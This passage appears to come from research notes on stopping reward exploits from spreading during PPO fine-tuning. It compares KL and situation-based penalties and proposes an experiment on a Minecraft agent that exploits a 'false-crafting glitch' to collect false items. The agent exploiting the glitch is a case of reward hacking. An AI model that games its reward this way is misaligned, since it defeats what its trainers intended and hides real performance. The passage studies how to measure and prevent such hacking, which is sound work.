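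Zhao and colleagues' penalty requires a second context in which the policy's behaviour should stay the same. The Minecraft agent has no system prompt, so removing one can't provide that context. For a robot that follows instructions, a different instruction could roughly serve the same purpose. PPO could train the robot to find chairs while the penalty preserves how it searches for beds. This would help only if an exploit learned while finding chairs would otherwise spread to the search for beds.

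The false-crafting glitch would make a good test case because researchers can count the false items. They could fine-tune the general Minecraft clone with no penalty, then with forward KL, reverse KL or a penalty on situations, each at several constant strengths. Plotting real tools made against false items collected would show whether any penalty strength lets the policy make real tools without collecting false items.
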